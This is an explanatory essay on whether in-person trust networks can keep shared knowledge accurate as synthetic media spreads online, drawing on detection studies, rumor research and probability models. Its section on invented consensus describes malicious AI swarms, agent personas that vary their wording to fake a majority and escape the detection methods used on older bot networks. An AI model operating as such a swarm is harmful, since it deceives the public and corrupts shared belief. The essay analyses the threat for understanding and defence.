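# Can in-person trust networks preserve shared knowledge when synthetic media floods online channels?

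## What would in-person networks have to protect, and from what?

An in-person trust network is a group of people who know each other face to face, pass on claims, and judge them partly by who vouches for them. A congregation, a night shift or the parents at a school gate can be one. Groups like these carried most news for most people until newspapers, broadcasting and the internet took over most of that role. Since late 2022, when OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, the internet has been filling with synthetic media, meaning text, images, audio or video that AI has generated or substantially altered. If that material makes online channels unreliable, people can still pass on news in person. It is much less clear whether doing so could keep a whole population's picture of events accurate, and the answer depends on what people stand to lose and how.

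### One damaged bridge

In December 2025 a magnitude 3.3 earthquake shook Lancashire, in northwest England. Nobody reported damage, but a photograph that spread on social media appeared to show the Carlisle Bridge in Lancaster badly broken. Network Rail, which runs Britain's tracks, stopped trains over the bridge for about an hour and a half while staff inspected it. The bridge was fine and the picture was fake, probably made with AI. *Trains cancelled over AI-manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (1News, 2025) reports that the scare delayed 32 passenger and freight services.

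A Lancaster resident who wants to know that night whether the bridge is standing can walk down to the river and look. If a neighbor tells her instead, she has testimony, meaning another person's word. "The bridge is down" is a rumor as long as it circulates without anyone having verified it, even if it is true. She should then ask where the neighbor got the claim. Provenance is the record of where a claim or recording came from and who passed it on. A neighbor whose brother drives trains over the bridge is a much better source than one who saw a picture on his phone, even if they use exactly the same words.

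The town has shared knowledge about the bridge when many residents hold a true, well-supported belief about it and can rely on each other to hold the same belief. This reliance matters as much as the belief. If a nurse knows the trains are running but her colleagues don't, she will arrive at an understaffed ward.

A network is captured when an outsider controls what its members believe or pass on. The outsider can plant a new member, or coerce, bribe or deceive an existing one. Someone who wanted the line shut could pay the train driver to lie. It would be cheaper to fool him with the picture, and every honest person who trusted him would then unknowingly vouch for a falsehood.

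### How much of the web AI writes

The Pew Research Center, a US polling and research organization, measured how much of the public web shows signs of AI authorship (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*). It sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots of the web taken between January 2021 and July 2026. In the July 2026 snapshot, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI authorship. Much of the web is older than ChatGPT, however, and the share was 35% among pages published since its release.

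Those figures are based on Open Pangram, software that looks for statistical patterns of word choice and sentence structure that are common in language models' writing and uncommon in people's. It gives each page a score between 0 (fully human) and 1 (fully AI). Pangram built it on the method of *EditLens* (2025), which measures the extent of AI editing, whereas older detectors gave a yes or a no. Pew's researchers counted every page that scored 0.2 or more, so the 10% includes pages that a person wrote and a chatbot then reworked.

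The Pew Research Center's methodology describes the study's weak points. Open Pangram flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT existed, and nearly all of those were presumably false alarms. When the researchers also ran 62,370 pages through Pangram's commercial model, the two models agreed 96% of the time. But both models class the great majority of pages as human, so they would agree on about 90% of pages by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 for a perfect match, was 0.61. The 35% figure covers only pages with a publication date, which make up 10% to 15% of the total, and may not hold for the rest. The snapshots also under-represent sites behind a login or a paywall, so the count missed a good deal of social media and private chat. The researchers analyzed only text, so they would have missed a fake photograph of a bridge.

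A larger study of the same archive, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), gives a much higher estimate for August 2026, at 24% of all pages and 32.8% of English-only pages. The researchers sampled 5.1 million pages in all languages and scored them with Open Pangram, adding a different kind of detector for the English ones. They used pages from before 2022 and test texts of known origin to estimate how often each detector raises false alarms or misses AI text, then corrected for both errors.

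Missed AI text probably doesn't explain the whole gap between 10% and 32.8%. Given a false-alarm rate of 1%, Open Pangram would have to catch fewer than three in ten AI pages to turn a true share of 32.8% into a count of 10%. Epoch AI, a research group, found that leading commercial detectors missed about 10% of AI passages written to imitate a particular author, which ought to be a hard case, though Open Pangram, which is free, may well do worse than the paid detectors. The two teams also counted different things. For instance, Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of text. A safe estimate is that AI had written or helped write somewhere between a tenth and a third of English-language pages by the summer of 2026. The share across all languages has been growing by about eight percentage points a year since early 2025.

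AI text has spread unevenly, which matters for local news. Visokay and colleagues ranked websites by how many well-linked sites link to them. They found AI text on 11.6% of pages in the most central tier, which includes the Internet Archive and the *Financial Times*, and on 27.5% in the least central, which includes small businesses, local organizations and personal sites. They also cite an audit by Russell and colleagues of 186,000 American newspaper articles from the summer of 2025, which detected AI use in about 9%, mostly in small local outlets. The rate for government sites was lower, at 5.8%.

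The counts show that readers can no longer assume a person vouched for the text, and that fluent, plausible text costs almost nothing to produce. They don't measure falsehood. A town clerk who asks a chatbot to tidy up an accurate notice about a bridge closure adds one page to the AI total without leaving the town any less informed.

### Whether people can tell

Viewers mostly can't spot synthetic video, which makes the quantity of it matter more. For *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed 973 US adults silent clips of everyday scenes in November 2025. Half the clips were real and half came from the generators Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. Participants classified 62.5% correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) found an average accuracy of 60% among 87 viewers, but results varied widely. Viewers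 caught 79% of clips animated from a still image and 43% of those generated from a written description alone.

Fabricated emergencies are closer to the Lancaster case. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) took the first frame of real footage of wars, disasters and similar events and used nine generators to fabricate what happened next. Reviewers recognized as fake 68.6% of the clips from open-source generators, 52.9% of those from closed commercial ones, and 40.7% of those from the best commercial one, Seedance 2.0. 633 of the fakes fooled all five reviewers.

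In the human study in *DF26* (2026), viewers called 25.2% of one generator's clips fake, and they called 24.0% of genuine clips fake. Viewers who can't tell fake clips from real ones will call both fake equally often, so this generator's clips were, for practical purposes, indistinguishable from real footage.

Results for still images are more mixed. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, recorded 54% accuracy on a set of deliberately difficult pictures. Many of the nine studies of fake faces gathered in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) found that untrained people performed near chance. But in Kim and Kim's *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026), 1,664 participants averaged 85.2% on portraits made in July 2025. That is well above the roughly two-thirds they could expect from answering "AI" every time, since the pool held two AI portraits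 for every real one. People do learn the look of a particular generation of tools. Training also helps; *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) found that a 30-minute course improved analysts' performance. It is unclear how long such skills remain useful once new generators appear. Kim and Kim also found that accuracy among phone users fell by about 0.6 points with each year of age, or some 24 points between a viewer of 25 and one of 65.

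Knowing someone might be expected to help most with detecting fakes of their voice. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, made clones from about four minutes of each speaker's recorded speech. Listeners judged the clones human 58% of the time and the real speakers 62%, a difference too small to distinguish from noise. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, found that listeners took a clone and its original for the same person about 80% of the time. But Lavan and colleagues' listeners did not know the speakers. They note that in earlier experiments with familiar voices, how favorably people rated a clone depended on how closely it resembled the real speaker. Someone who knows the speaker, such as a mother, may therefore do better than a lab participant, but that advantage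 is too uncertain to rely on heavily.

Xue and colleagues asked participants how likely they would be to share each clip in a chat with family or friends. The more a participant's confidence exceeded their accuracy, the more willing they were to share clips and the more inclined they were to take them for real. This association doesn't establish which causes which. Still, it suggests that a friend who forwards a fake will often sound sure of it, which is one way fabrications get from the feed into conversation.

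### Believing, dismissing, and counting heads

Synthetic media can damage what a population knows in three ways, and the evidence for them is far from equal.

People have often believed false content. The Lancaster picture stopped trains. *The Generative AI Paradox* (Ferrara, 2026) recounts a fraud that Hong Kong police described in early 2024, in which an employee joined what looked like a confidential video meeting with senior colleagues and then authorized large transfers. The fraudsters had fabricated the meeting from public video and voice recordings. The employee relied on familiar faces and voices, as members of an in-person network do, but he was not in the same room as his colleagues.

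People can also dismiss true content as fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this the liar's dividend. Once everyone knows that recordings can be fabricated, a person caught on a genuine one can deny it and hope for the benefit of the doubt. Ferrara describes a society that can fail through credulity or cynicism, and the liar's dividend depends on cynicism. In survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, published in 2024, the political scientists Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno found that politicians who called a true scandal misinformation regained some support when voters had read about the scandal, but found no such gain when voters had seen video of it. They collected the data before convincing fake video was common, so video may now offer less protection against false denials.

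Detection studies offer some evidence that viewers have come to doubt real footage. In Sarfraz and colleagues' experiment, viewers wrongly called 36% of the real clips AI-generated, and they were wrong about half the time with real footage of natural scenery. Asking people to look for fakes makes them more suspicious than usual, so the everyday error rate is likely lower. But when an official loudly insists during a crisis that a video is fake, viewers become suspicious in much the same way.

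Invented consensus is the third way, and the hardest to see. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities and memories and pursue a common goal while varying what they say. The agents also adapt to responses as they arrive, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. Investigators caught older networks of automated accounts because they posted near-copies of the same message. A swarm's members would be harder to catch this way because each would have its own slang, schedule and life story.

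Synthetic media can exploit people's habit of taking a claim more seriously when many others report it. This habit usually serves them well, and it is reasonable provided the sources are independent, meaning that their reports do not derive from one another or from a common origin. If one operator runs a thousand online accounts that each lament a broken bridge in different words, they look like a thousand witnesses but amount to at most one.

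Schroeder and colleagues separate documented trends from projections. The documented evidence includes deepfakes and fabricated news outlets in the 2024 election campaigns of Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, and laboratory studies in which language models shifted deep-seated beliefs. They also cite the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which duplicates articles across hundreds of sites that few humans visit, apparently to get them into future language models' training data. Individual AI personas can also be convincing. In one study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), participants who had chatted for five minutes mistook text from OpenAI's GPT-4o for a human's 77% of the time. Schroeder and colleagues make only conditional claims about the larger harms, in which a swarm fakes a majority and so produces a real one.

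Russia's 2016 influence operation on Twitter is a reason for caution about those claims. The Internet Research Agency ran it on a large scale with human staff, but one percent of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues answer that AI removes the limits of cost and pace that held the operation back. They may be right, but cheaper posts don't necessarily persuade readers, and the case that AI swarms could move whole populations is still an inference from their capabilities. Schroeder and colleagues also expect that some people who suspect the crowd is fake will withdraw into smaller, more private groups, where they will gain context and safety but lose contact across social divides.

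### Do recordings keep people honest?

*Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020), by the philosopher Regina Rini, gives a reason to think deepfakes could make even face-to-face talk, where the speaker can't be faked, less reliable. People get most of what they know from testimony, which is only as good as speakers' reasons for being honest and careful. Rini argues that recordings supply some of those reasons in two ways. A recording can correct a particular piece of testimony after the fact, as when a politician denies a remark and someone plays the tape. People who know they might be recorded also have a reason to be honest and careful, even if they are never caught. Both effects depend on a general presumption that a recording settles the matter, and deepfakes weaken that presumption. On this argument, the worst damage can occur even if no deepfake fools anyone, because speakers who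 can dismiss a recording as fake have less to fear from lying or carelessness, so ordinary testimony gets worse.

Joshua Habgood-Coote, also a philosopher, argues in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse* (2023) that this gives recording technology too much credit, because recordings never supported knowledge by themselves. People could learn from photographs because photographers, editors and archivists worked under social norms about how to make, handle and publish them, and lost standing when they broke those norms. Doctored photographs are nearly as old as photography, and they did not destroy public knowledge. Habgood-Coote does not claim deepfakes are harmless, but he attributes the problem to how societies organize their practices of finding things out, and he criticizes proposed remedies for concentrating on technology.

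The Lancaster case partly supports both Habgood-Coote and Rini. In *Railways*, a written answer to Parliament, the rail minister, Hendy (2025), explained that Network Rail had treated the image like any other unconfirmed report, such as a phone call from a member of the public. He listed driver reports, CCTV, structural monitoring and inspection by staff as ways to check such reports. Network Rail did not treat a photograph as conclusive and had an established routine for finding out, which is a very good illustration of Habgood-Coote's view. But CCTV is a recording. It still counts as evidence because Network Rail can establish whose camera it is and who has handled the footage, so Rini's backstop survives there as long as the provenance is good.

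Habgood-Coote's reassurance applies only partly to a neighborhood, which has no inspectors or control room. A neighborhood does have its own sanction, because people who lie have to keep facing those they lied to. A man who invents a story about what the mayor said at last night's meeting used to risk being contradicted by a phone video. Even if video no longer settles anything, he still has to see the same people next week. For in-person networks, the disagreement between Rini and Habgood-Coote therefore depends on how honest and careful people actually are when only their standing with one another holds them to it. Periods when hardly anyone carried a camera are the natural place to look for evidence.

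### Accuracy, speed and resistance to capture

Whatever the setting, three tests apply to a network that is supposed to preserve shared knowledge.

Accuracy is the share of claims that are true in the form that reaches most members. Retelling introduces copying errors, unintended changes that can turn "they are inspecting the bridge" into "the bridge is closed." Accuracy also has to account for true claims that members wrongly reject, because a group that rejected every claim would avoid fakes but know nothing.

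Speed is the time a claim takes to reach the people who need it. Corrections need to be timed separately because they may travel more slowly than the errors they correct. Network Rail used staff and instruments to establish within ninety minutes that the bridge was sound. If that news takes until the following afternoon to get round the town, it is accurate but too late to help anyone who had to travel in the morning.

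Resistance to capture is measured by how many members, and which ones, an outsider would have to plant, coerce, bribe or deceive to get most of the network to repeat a chosen claim. Doing well on the other two tests doesn't guarantee it, since a network can be right about bridges for years while nobody has a reason to mislead it. The tests also conflict. Checking news delays it, and a town that gets all its railway news from one well-placed train driver will get it quickly and accurately only until someone coerces, bribes or deceives the driver.

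## When does word from several trusted people amount to good evidence?

Suppose the Lancaster resident can't walk down to the river on the night of the earthquake and asks around instead. She initially thinks there is a 10% chance the bridge is damaged. A neighbor tells her that it is. She knows him well enough to judge that he would report damage 80% of the time if there were any and 20% of the time if there were none. He is therefore four times as likely to report damage if the bridge is damaged as if it isn't.

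On 1,000 nights like this one, the bridge would be damaged on 100, and he would report damage on 80 of those. It would be sound on the other 900, and he would report damage on 180 of them. Only 80 of his 260 reports would be true, so his word raises the probability of damage from 10% to 31%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability from evidence, gives the same answer faster. The odds of damage start at 1 to 9, and his report multiplies them by four to 4 to 9, which is a probability of 31%.

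Two more neighbors, just as reliable, now tell her the same thing. If the three are independent sources, each report multiplies the odds by four, bringing them to 64 to 9, a probability of 88%. If all three are repeating one post, the two new reports add no evidence and the probability is still 31%.

Usually she won't know which of these is the case, and even a small suspicion of a common source makes their agreement much weaker evidence. If she puts the chance of a common source at 10%, their agreement brings the probability of damage to 69%. If she puts it at 50%, the probability is 41%. Agreement among more people can leave her less certain. If she starts with the same 10% suspicion and ten people all report damage, the probability is only 50%, because ten independent people who each notice real damage 80% of the time would all report it only about one time in nine. Perfect agreement is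 therefore a sign of copying. One dissenter among the ten would have left her almost certain of the damage, since people who had all copied one source would not have disagreed.

She can do much better by asking each of them how they know. Their answers move her estimate toward 88% or back toward 31%, and it is easier to ask a neighbor than a stranger's account.

### Followers, filters and the weight of agreement

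In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman considers whether a novice choosing between disagreeing experts should side with the larger group. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand followers are exactly as reliable as the guru, but their agreement gives the novice no more reason to believe him than his own word does. Goldman makes the same point about rumors. Hearing a story from several people is no better evidence than hearing it from one if they all accepted it uncritically from the same source.

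Goldman's proof uses the odds calculation for two believers, X and Y. Their joint testimony multiplies the odds by the weight of X's belief and by a further ratio, which is the chance that Y agrees with X when the claim is true divided by the chance that Y agrees with X when it is false. A blind follower always agrees, so the ratio is 1 and Y adds no evidence. The ratio is also 1 if Y agrees with X 40% of the time, whether X is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

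A second person's agreement adds evidence only if they are more likely to agree when the first person is right than when the first person is wrong. They might have seen the event separately, or heard the first person's reasons and looked for flaws without finding any. Suppose a neighbor sometimes checks a train driver's claims, and so repeats 80% of the true ones and 40% of the false ones. His agreement then doubles the odds that a claim is true. If the driver's word alone raises a resident's confidence in a claim from 10% to 31%, the neighbor's agreement raises it to 47%. A second independent witness as reliable as the driver would have raised it to 64%.

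People's reports can lack independence even when nobody has copied anyone else. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett proposes asking whether one could have predicted the agreement in advance. In Barnett's example, one person sexes chickens by their head movements and millions of others do it by their strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time. When the methods disagree about a particular bird, the millions should count for no more than the one, although none of them copied anybody. A convincing fake photograph of a collapsed bridge has the same effect. A hundred neighbors can look at it separately and honestly conclude that the bridge is down, but anyone who has heard from one of them could have predicted what the other ninety-nine would say.

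David Coady thinks Goldman gives followers too little credit. Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, rejects the principle that dependent opinions never add weight and offers a qualified defense of siding with the more widely held view. Part of his case is that people can be good at recognizing who is well informed, as Alexandra (2014) explains in *What to Believe Now*, a critical notice of Coady's book of the same name. If railway workers consistently repeat one driver's news and ignore another's, their choice is evidence that the first driver is better informed. Barnett reports a similar argument by the philosopher Jennifer Lackey. If a student copies a classmate's exam answer after checking that the classmate is good at logic, the copying gives an onlooker some evidence of the classmate's ability, which copying without checking would not.

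In *Rumour Has It* (2006), David Coady applies the idea to rumor and argues that the usual case against believing rumors is extremely weak. Each hearer decides whether to repeat a story, and people don't like to look gullible, so implausible stories should die out. A rumor that has traveled far has survived many such decisions, which Coady takes as some evidence that it is true. In *Have You Heard?* (2013), Dentith adds that a person who asks "Have you heard?" is often inviting the listener to confirm or deny the story, which is a kind of fact-checking. Dentith distinguishes this from rumor-mongering, the malicious or careless spreading of stories. C. A. J. Coady, whom Dentith also discusses, regards rumor as a diseased form of testimony, because it can begin in speculation and people embellish it as they pass it on.

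David Coady's filter can be expressed by applying Goldman's ratio once for each hearer. If each of six hearers in a row repeats true claims 80% of the time and false ones 40% of the time, the odds of a claim that gets past all six double six times. They end up 64 times higher, the same increase that three independent witnesses would produce. But if the hearers repeat false claims 70% of the time, the chain multiplies the odds by only 2.2. That raises the probability of a claim from 10% to 20%, less than one decent witness would. Goldman and Coady can therefore both be right, depending on how well hearers tell true claims from false ones.

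Word from several trusted people is weak evidence when the claim rests on good synthetic video. Viewers called one generator's clips fake about as often as they called real footage fake, so their verdict was about equally likely whether the clip was real or synthetic, a likelihood ratio of almost exactly 1. Combining the verdicts of more such viewers would still give a ratio of about 1. If people prefer repeating an exciting falsehood to a dull truth, the ratio falls below 1 and a story's popularity is evidence against it.

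Alexandra's main objection is that hearers filter for what seems plausible to them. In a group that shares false beliefs, stories that fit those beliefs will flourish, as the blood libel did among medieval anti-Semites. Its members' filters are not independent either, since everyone makes the same mistake. Alexandra accepts that Coady's account fits many workplaces, where researchers have found that rumors tend to be accurate and to become more so as they circulate. Employees have a stake in the truth, several of them hold relevant information, and in a small, stable group they learn who is unreliable. Many in-person trust networks meet those conditions for local news, but far fewer do for news from abroad.

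### "I would have heard by now"

Silence in a network can also be evidence. If the resident sees a picture of the wrecked bridge online at noon, and by evening nobody at work has mentioned it, she may reason that she would have heard if it were true. In an interview with Iran Daily, *Scholars need brutally honest feedbacks to keep them honest* (2023), Sanford Goldberg, a philosopher at Northwestern University, explained when this reasoning is sound. Her sources must cover that kind of event and report it competently, enough time must have passed, and she must be where the news would reach her. Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, add a requirement they credit to the philosopher Axel Gelfert, that news must spread beyond whoever first picks it up. If a train driver knows about the damage but has told nobody, his friends' silence is not evidence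 that the bridge is intact.

The strength of the inference depends mostly on coverage, meaning how likely news of real damage was to reach her. Ignoring false alarms, if such news would have reached her by evening nine times in ten, silence lowers a 10% suspicion to about 1%. If it would have reached her only three times in ten, silence lowers the suspicion only to about 7%. Silence from several people is also weaker evidence when they share a source. If ten colleagues all get their railway news from the same driver, their silence is no more informative than one person's.

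The best use of an in-person network against fabrication may be to check whether people nearby have noticed a reported event. Someone can flood a person's feed with reports of a disaster in her town, but it is harder to explain why nobody she meets has noticed it. Her colleagues can't observe an event on another continent themselves, so their silence about it reflects only what is in their feeds.

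### What retelling does to a fact

So far each person has passed on exactly what they heard. In practice people make copying errors, and the simplest model of them treats the news as a yes-or-no fact that flips with probability e at each retelling. Let p be the chance that the current holder has it right. The next holder has it right if the current one is right and the retelling is accurate, or if the current one is wrong and the retelling happens to flip it back:

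next p = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

Subtracting one half from both sides shows that each retelling multiplies the distance between p and one half by (1 − 2e). An eyewitness starts at p = 1, so after n retellings the chance that the fact is right is

(1 + (1 − 2e)^n) / 2

With a 5% error rate per retelling, the chance that the last person's version is correct is 95% after one retelling, 77% after six and 56% after twenty. It approaches 50%, at which point that version is unrelated to what happened. Retelling also weakens a witness's report as evidence. If the resident had heard her neighbor's report through six intermediaries, it would have raised her confidence from 10% to 18% instead of 31%.

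The 5% error rate is only an illustration, and laboratory retelling experiments give a better idea of real rates. There is some evidence on the length of real chains. The sociologist Christina Dalrymple asked 168 residents of North Bay, Ontario, how they had learned of an explosion downtown the day before. According to Lawson and Butts, in *Information Transmission Through Human Informants*, every chain that Dalrymple could trace back to an eyewitness had fewer than eight links. So for news of a local event, the figure for six retellings is more realistic than the one for twenty. This may not hold for history passed down over decades.

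### Asking three people instead of one

Cross-checking changes the result dramatically. Suppose that news moves through a large population in rounds, and that everyone in each round asks three randomly chosen people from the round before and adopts the majority version. Let a be the share of the previous round who have the fact right. Any one answer reaches the listener correctly with probability

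q = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

The majority is right if all three answers are right, which has probability q³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3q²(1 − q). The share of people who have it right in the new round is the sum, 3q² − 2q³. If the error rate is 5% and everyone starts out right, q is 95% and the new share is 99.3%. The share falls to 99.1% in the next round and settles at 99.0%, a loss of one percentage point at an error rate that ruins a single chain.

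To see where it settles for other error rates, take the lead, meaning the share who are right minus the share who are wrong. Retelling multiplies the lead by (1 − 2e). Taking the majority of three then turns a lead of y into (3y − y³)/2, so it enlarges a small lead by nearly half. The two effects balance when

lead² = (1 − 6e) / (1 − 2e)³

At an error rate of 15%, the lead settles at 0.54, which means 77% of people have the fact right. At exactly 1/6, the right-hand side is zero. Retelling multiplies the lead by two thirds and the majority vote multiplies it by at most three halves, so the vote can no longer make up the loss. At error rates of 1/6 or higher, accuracy drifts slowly to 50%. With a 20% error rate, it is still 62% after ten rounds, compared with 50.3% for a single chain.

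The threshold goes back to John von Neumann, who asked whether a reliable computer could be built from unreliable parts. He found 1/6 by a similar calculation, which he did not make rigorous. *Broadcasting on Random Directed Acyclic Graphs* (Makur, Mossel and Polyanskiy, 2018) proves a version for news spreading through a directed acyclic graph, a network in which information only moves forward, from earlier holders to later ones. In the model, people make errors independently and at the same rate, and all follow the majority rule. If the error rate is below 1/6, the majority version stays better than a coin toss through any number of rounds, provided that round k has at least a constant C times the logarithm of k people. Above 1/6, nobody can recover the original, even with every member's version and a full map of who asked whom, unless the groups grow exponentially.

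The threshold rises as people ask more sources. By Makur and colleagues' formula, it is 23% for five sources and 27% for seven, and it approaches 50% as the number grows. With only two sources, there is no majority when they disagree. People can instead alternate between rounds in which they accept a claim if either source reports it and rounds in which they require both, which gives a threshold of about 9%.

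Group size is the condition most likely to fail in practice. The proof's constant is about 230 when the error rate is 5% and about 37,000 when it is 15%, which gives groups of roughly 690 and 111,000 people, respectively, in the twentieth round. Those sizes are sufficient for the proof, and much smaller groups can do well for a while. But Makur and colleagues also prove that if groups grow too slowly, every rule eventually fails. A group of fixed size will sooner or later have a round in which most members get the fact wrong, and their successors will preserve the mistake.

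### Facts that no member holds reliably

People can recover a fact from a network even if asking any one member is barely better than guessing. Imagine 1,000 separate chains, each starting from a different eyewitness and running for twenty retellings, with a 5% chance of error at each retelling. The person at the end of each chain would be right 56% of the time. Someone who polled all 1,000 of these people would expect about 560 right answers, give or take 16, and the majority would be right more than 99.9% of the time.

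Real chains usually branch from a few witnesses, so one early mistake affects everyone downstream. In the simplest case, which mathematicians call broadcasting on a tree, each person hears the news from one source and tells b others, with an error rate of e. Each round, the number of people grows by a factor of b, while the percentage lead of right answers over wrong ones shrinks by a factor of (1 − 2e). The surplus of right answers therefore grows by a factor of b(1 − 2e), while chance fluctuations in it grow by a factor of √b. The surplus outgrows the fluctuations if b(1 − 2e)² is greater than 1, which is also the exact condition for recovering the original fact better than by guessing. Telling two people is enough at an error rate of 5% but just fails at 15%, where each person must tell three. However, twenty rounds of telling two people takes about a million people in the last round alone,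 whereas cross-checking can preserve the fact in groups that hardly grow.

In *Broadcasting in random recursive DAGS*, Briend, Devroye and Lugosi (2025) studied a network that is more like a community. Members join one at a time, and each newcomer asks three random existing members, who may include founders. If the error rate is below 1/6, the network settles on one version. At an error rate of 5%, 99% of members hold that version. The founders' version is more likely to prevail, but the other one can if early newcomers get it wrong, so near-unanimity doesn't prove that a community has remembered correctly.

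At error rates between 1/6 and 1/3, the share of members holding each version approaches 50% as the network grows, yet a count of the whole network still beats guessing because the lead shrinks slowly enough to stay larger than chance fluctuations. At an error rate of 25%, for instance, the surplus of one version grows roughly as the three-quarter power of the membership, and the fluctuations grow as its square root. With 10,000 members, the surplus is on the order of 1,000 and the fluctuations are on the order of 100, though any one member would be right only about 55% of the time. The count can still mislead, because errors among the first few members can tip the surplus the wrong way. In Makur and colleagues' model, the same error rates destroy the fact completely because people consult only the previous round, whereas newcomers in Briend and colleagues' model sometimes reach a founder.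 A community that keeps asking its oldest witnesses has a similar advantage, but it would take a pollster or a historian, not an ordinary member, to make use of a thin surplus spread over thousands of people.

### Real circles of friends

The majority-of-three model assumes that people choose their sources at random from a large group. But friends form small clusters and tend to have heard things from each other. The table shows how much this matters. In the second arrangement, one person tells three friends, and all three tell the next person, who takes the majority version and tells three more. In the third, each member of a group of three hears from all three members of the previous group, and everyone in the first group saw the event.

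| Arrangement | 5% error, 6 retellings | 5% error, 20 retellings | 15% error, 6 retellings | 15% error, 20 retellings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single chain | 77% | 56% | 56% | 50% |
| Three friends who share one source | 93% | 80% | 65% | 51% |
| Groups of three, all cross-checking | 99% | 98% | 80% | 60% |
| Large groups, three random sources | 99% | 99% | 83% | 78% |

Three careful friends preserve a fact nearly as well as a crowd when errors are rare, but only large groups preserve it for long when errors are common. Friends who share a source can correct each other's mishearing but not the source's mistakes. After twenty retellings at the lower error rate, their accuracy is 80%, compared with 98% for friends with separate sources.

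Errors in real conversation also tend to go in one direction. Suppose that "the bridge is fine" turns into "the bridge is down" in 8% of retellings, because damage makes a better story, and that the reverse happens in 2%. If the bridge is fine and the first person says so, a single chain of twenty retellings will end with "the bridge is down" 70% of the time, and that figure approaches 80% as the chain gets longer. Planted liars are an even harder problem, because they push in the same direction every time. People also don't reliably go with the majority of the reports they hear. Many believe whoever told them first, or whoever they like best.

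Lawson and Butts built a simulation that includes some of this, motivated by emergency responders who have to work out what happened at an incident from the people there. Each simulated person has a baseline chance of asserting a given fact without having heard it, and hearing it multiplies the odds by a set amount. With a baseline of 20% and a multiplier of 16, for example, a person who has heard the fact reports it 80% of the time, like the neighbor in Lancaster. Facts with a low baseline tend to disappear as people talk, and those with a high baseline generate false reports.

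In the simplest version of the simulation, with a single fact, more people reported the fact when more had witnessed it, but Lawson and Butts call the difference "depressingly subtle". A responder with three informants could not tell whether the fact was real. This is much worse than the 88% from three independent neighbors, and one likely reason is that these informants had all been talking to each other. The simulation has everyone talk to everyone else at every step, which is extreme even for a crowd at an accident. Lawson and Butts calibrated a version with several facts on a famous laboratory study of retelling from the 1940s, and they used no data on actual friendships. The results also depend heavily on the chosen baselines and multipliers, so they don't show that three informants are useless in general. But they are a good reason for the responder to question witnesses separately,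 before the witnesses have talked to each other.

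## How accurate were rumors in wartime?

The Second World War gave American researchers reason to study rumors, and they reached opposite conclusions about whether to trust them. Two psychologists who had volunteers retell descriptions of pictures concluded that nobody should act on a rumor. A sociologist who studied soldiers in the South Pacific found that many of their rumors became more accurate as they spread. Much of the disagreement comes from whether the people spreading a rumor could reach someone who knew the facts.

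### Twenty details through seven people

Gordon Allport and Leo Postman described their experiments in *The Basic Psychology of Rumor* (1945), which Schramm (1960) reprinted in *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication*. They showed an audience a picture on a screen, usually a lively scene such as a battle or a subway car. Someone described it in about twenty details to a volunteer who couldn't see it. That volunteer repeated the description to a second, who came in from the next room, and the second repeated it to a third, and so on through six or seven people, while the audience compared each version with the picture. More than forty groups took part, including students, Army trainees, hospital patients and police officers.

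In the 11 experiments for which Allport and Postman plotted the losses, about 70% of the details disappeared within five or six retellings, although hardly any time passed between hearing and telling. On average, each retelling lost about 20% of the remaining details, with the heaviest losses at the start. Once only a few short phrases were left, people repeated them almost word for word. The psychologists called this shortening leveling. It removes information without necessarily making an account false. For example, a report that a bridge is closed can lose the reason for the closure and still be accurate.

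The details that survived became more prominent, a change called sharpening. In one series, every volunteer repeated that a man was "remonstrating" with a boy, apparently because the word was unusual. In the retellings, one large figure in a picture became four people, and a train standing at a station became a moving train.

The third process, assimilation, distorted the stories most. Volunteers changed details to fit what they expected or cared about. They said a Red Cross truck loaded with explosives was carrying medical supplies, and they moved a drugstore from the middle of a block to the corner, where Americans expect a drugstore to be. When police officers retold a scene that included a policeman, they built the whole story around him and took his side.

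The best-known picture showed a white man holding a razor while arguing with a Black man. In more than half of the experiments that used it, the final retelling put the razor in the Black man's hand. The volunteers never saw the picture and were retelling what they had heard. Treadway and McCloskey (1989) pointed out in *Effects of racial stereotypes on eyewitness performance* that later writers relied on inaccurate accounts of the study when they cited it as proof that stereotypes make eyewitnesses misperceive events.

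If the razor had about an 11% chance of changing hands at each retelling and never changed back, it would be in the wrong hand half the time after six retellings. Errors that all go the same way are harder to correct than random ones. In a large group, the majority-of-three rule fails when the rate of such errors exceeds one in nine, also about 11%, compared with one in six for random errors.

### What the laboratory left out

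Allport and Postman admitted five differences between their experiment and ordinary talk. They expected four of these to make the laboratory versions more accurate than real rumors. The volunteers were told to be accurate, retold the story at once, had no personal stake in it, and spoke in front of an audience, which made them cautious. Without an audience, they reported twice as many details. The fifth difference made accuracy harder, because the volunteers couldn't ask the previous speaker any questions.

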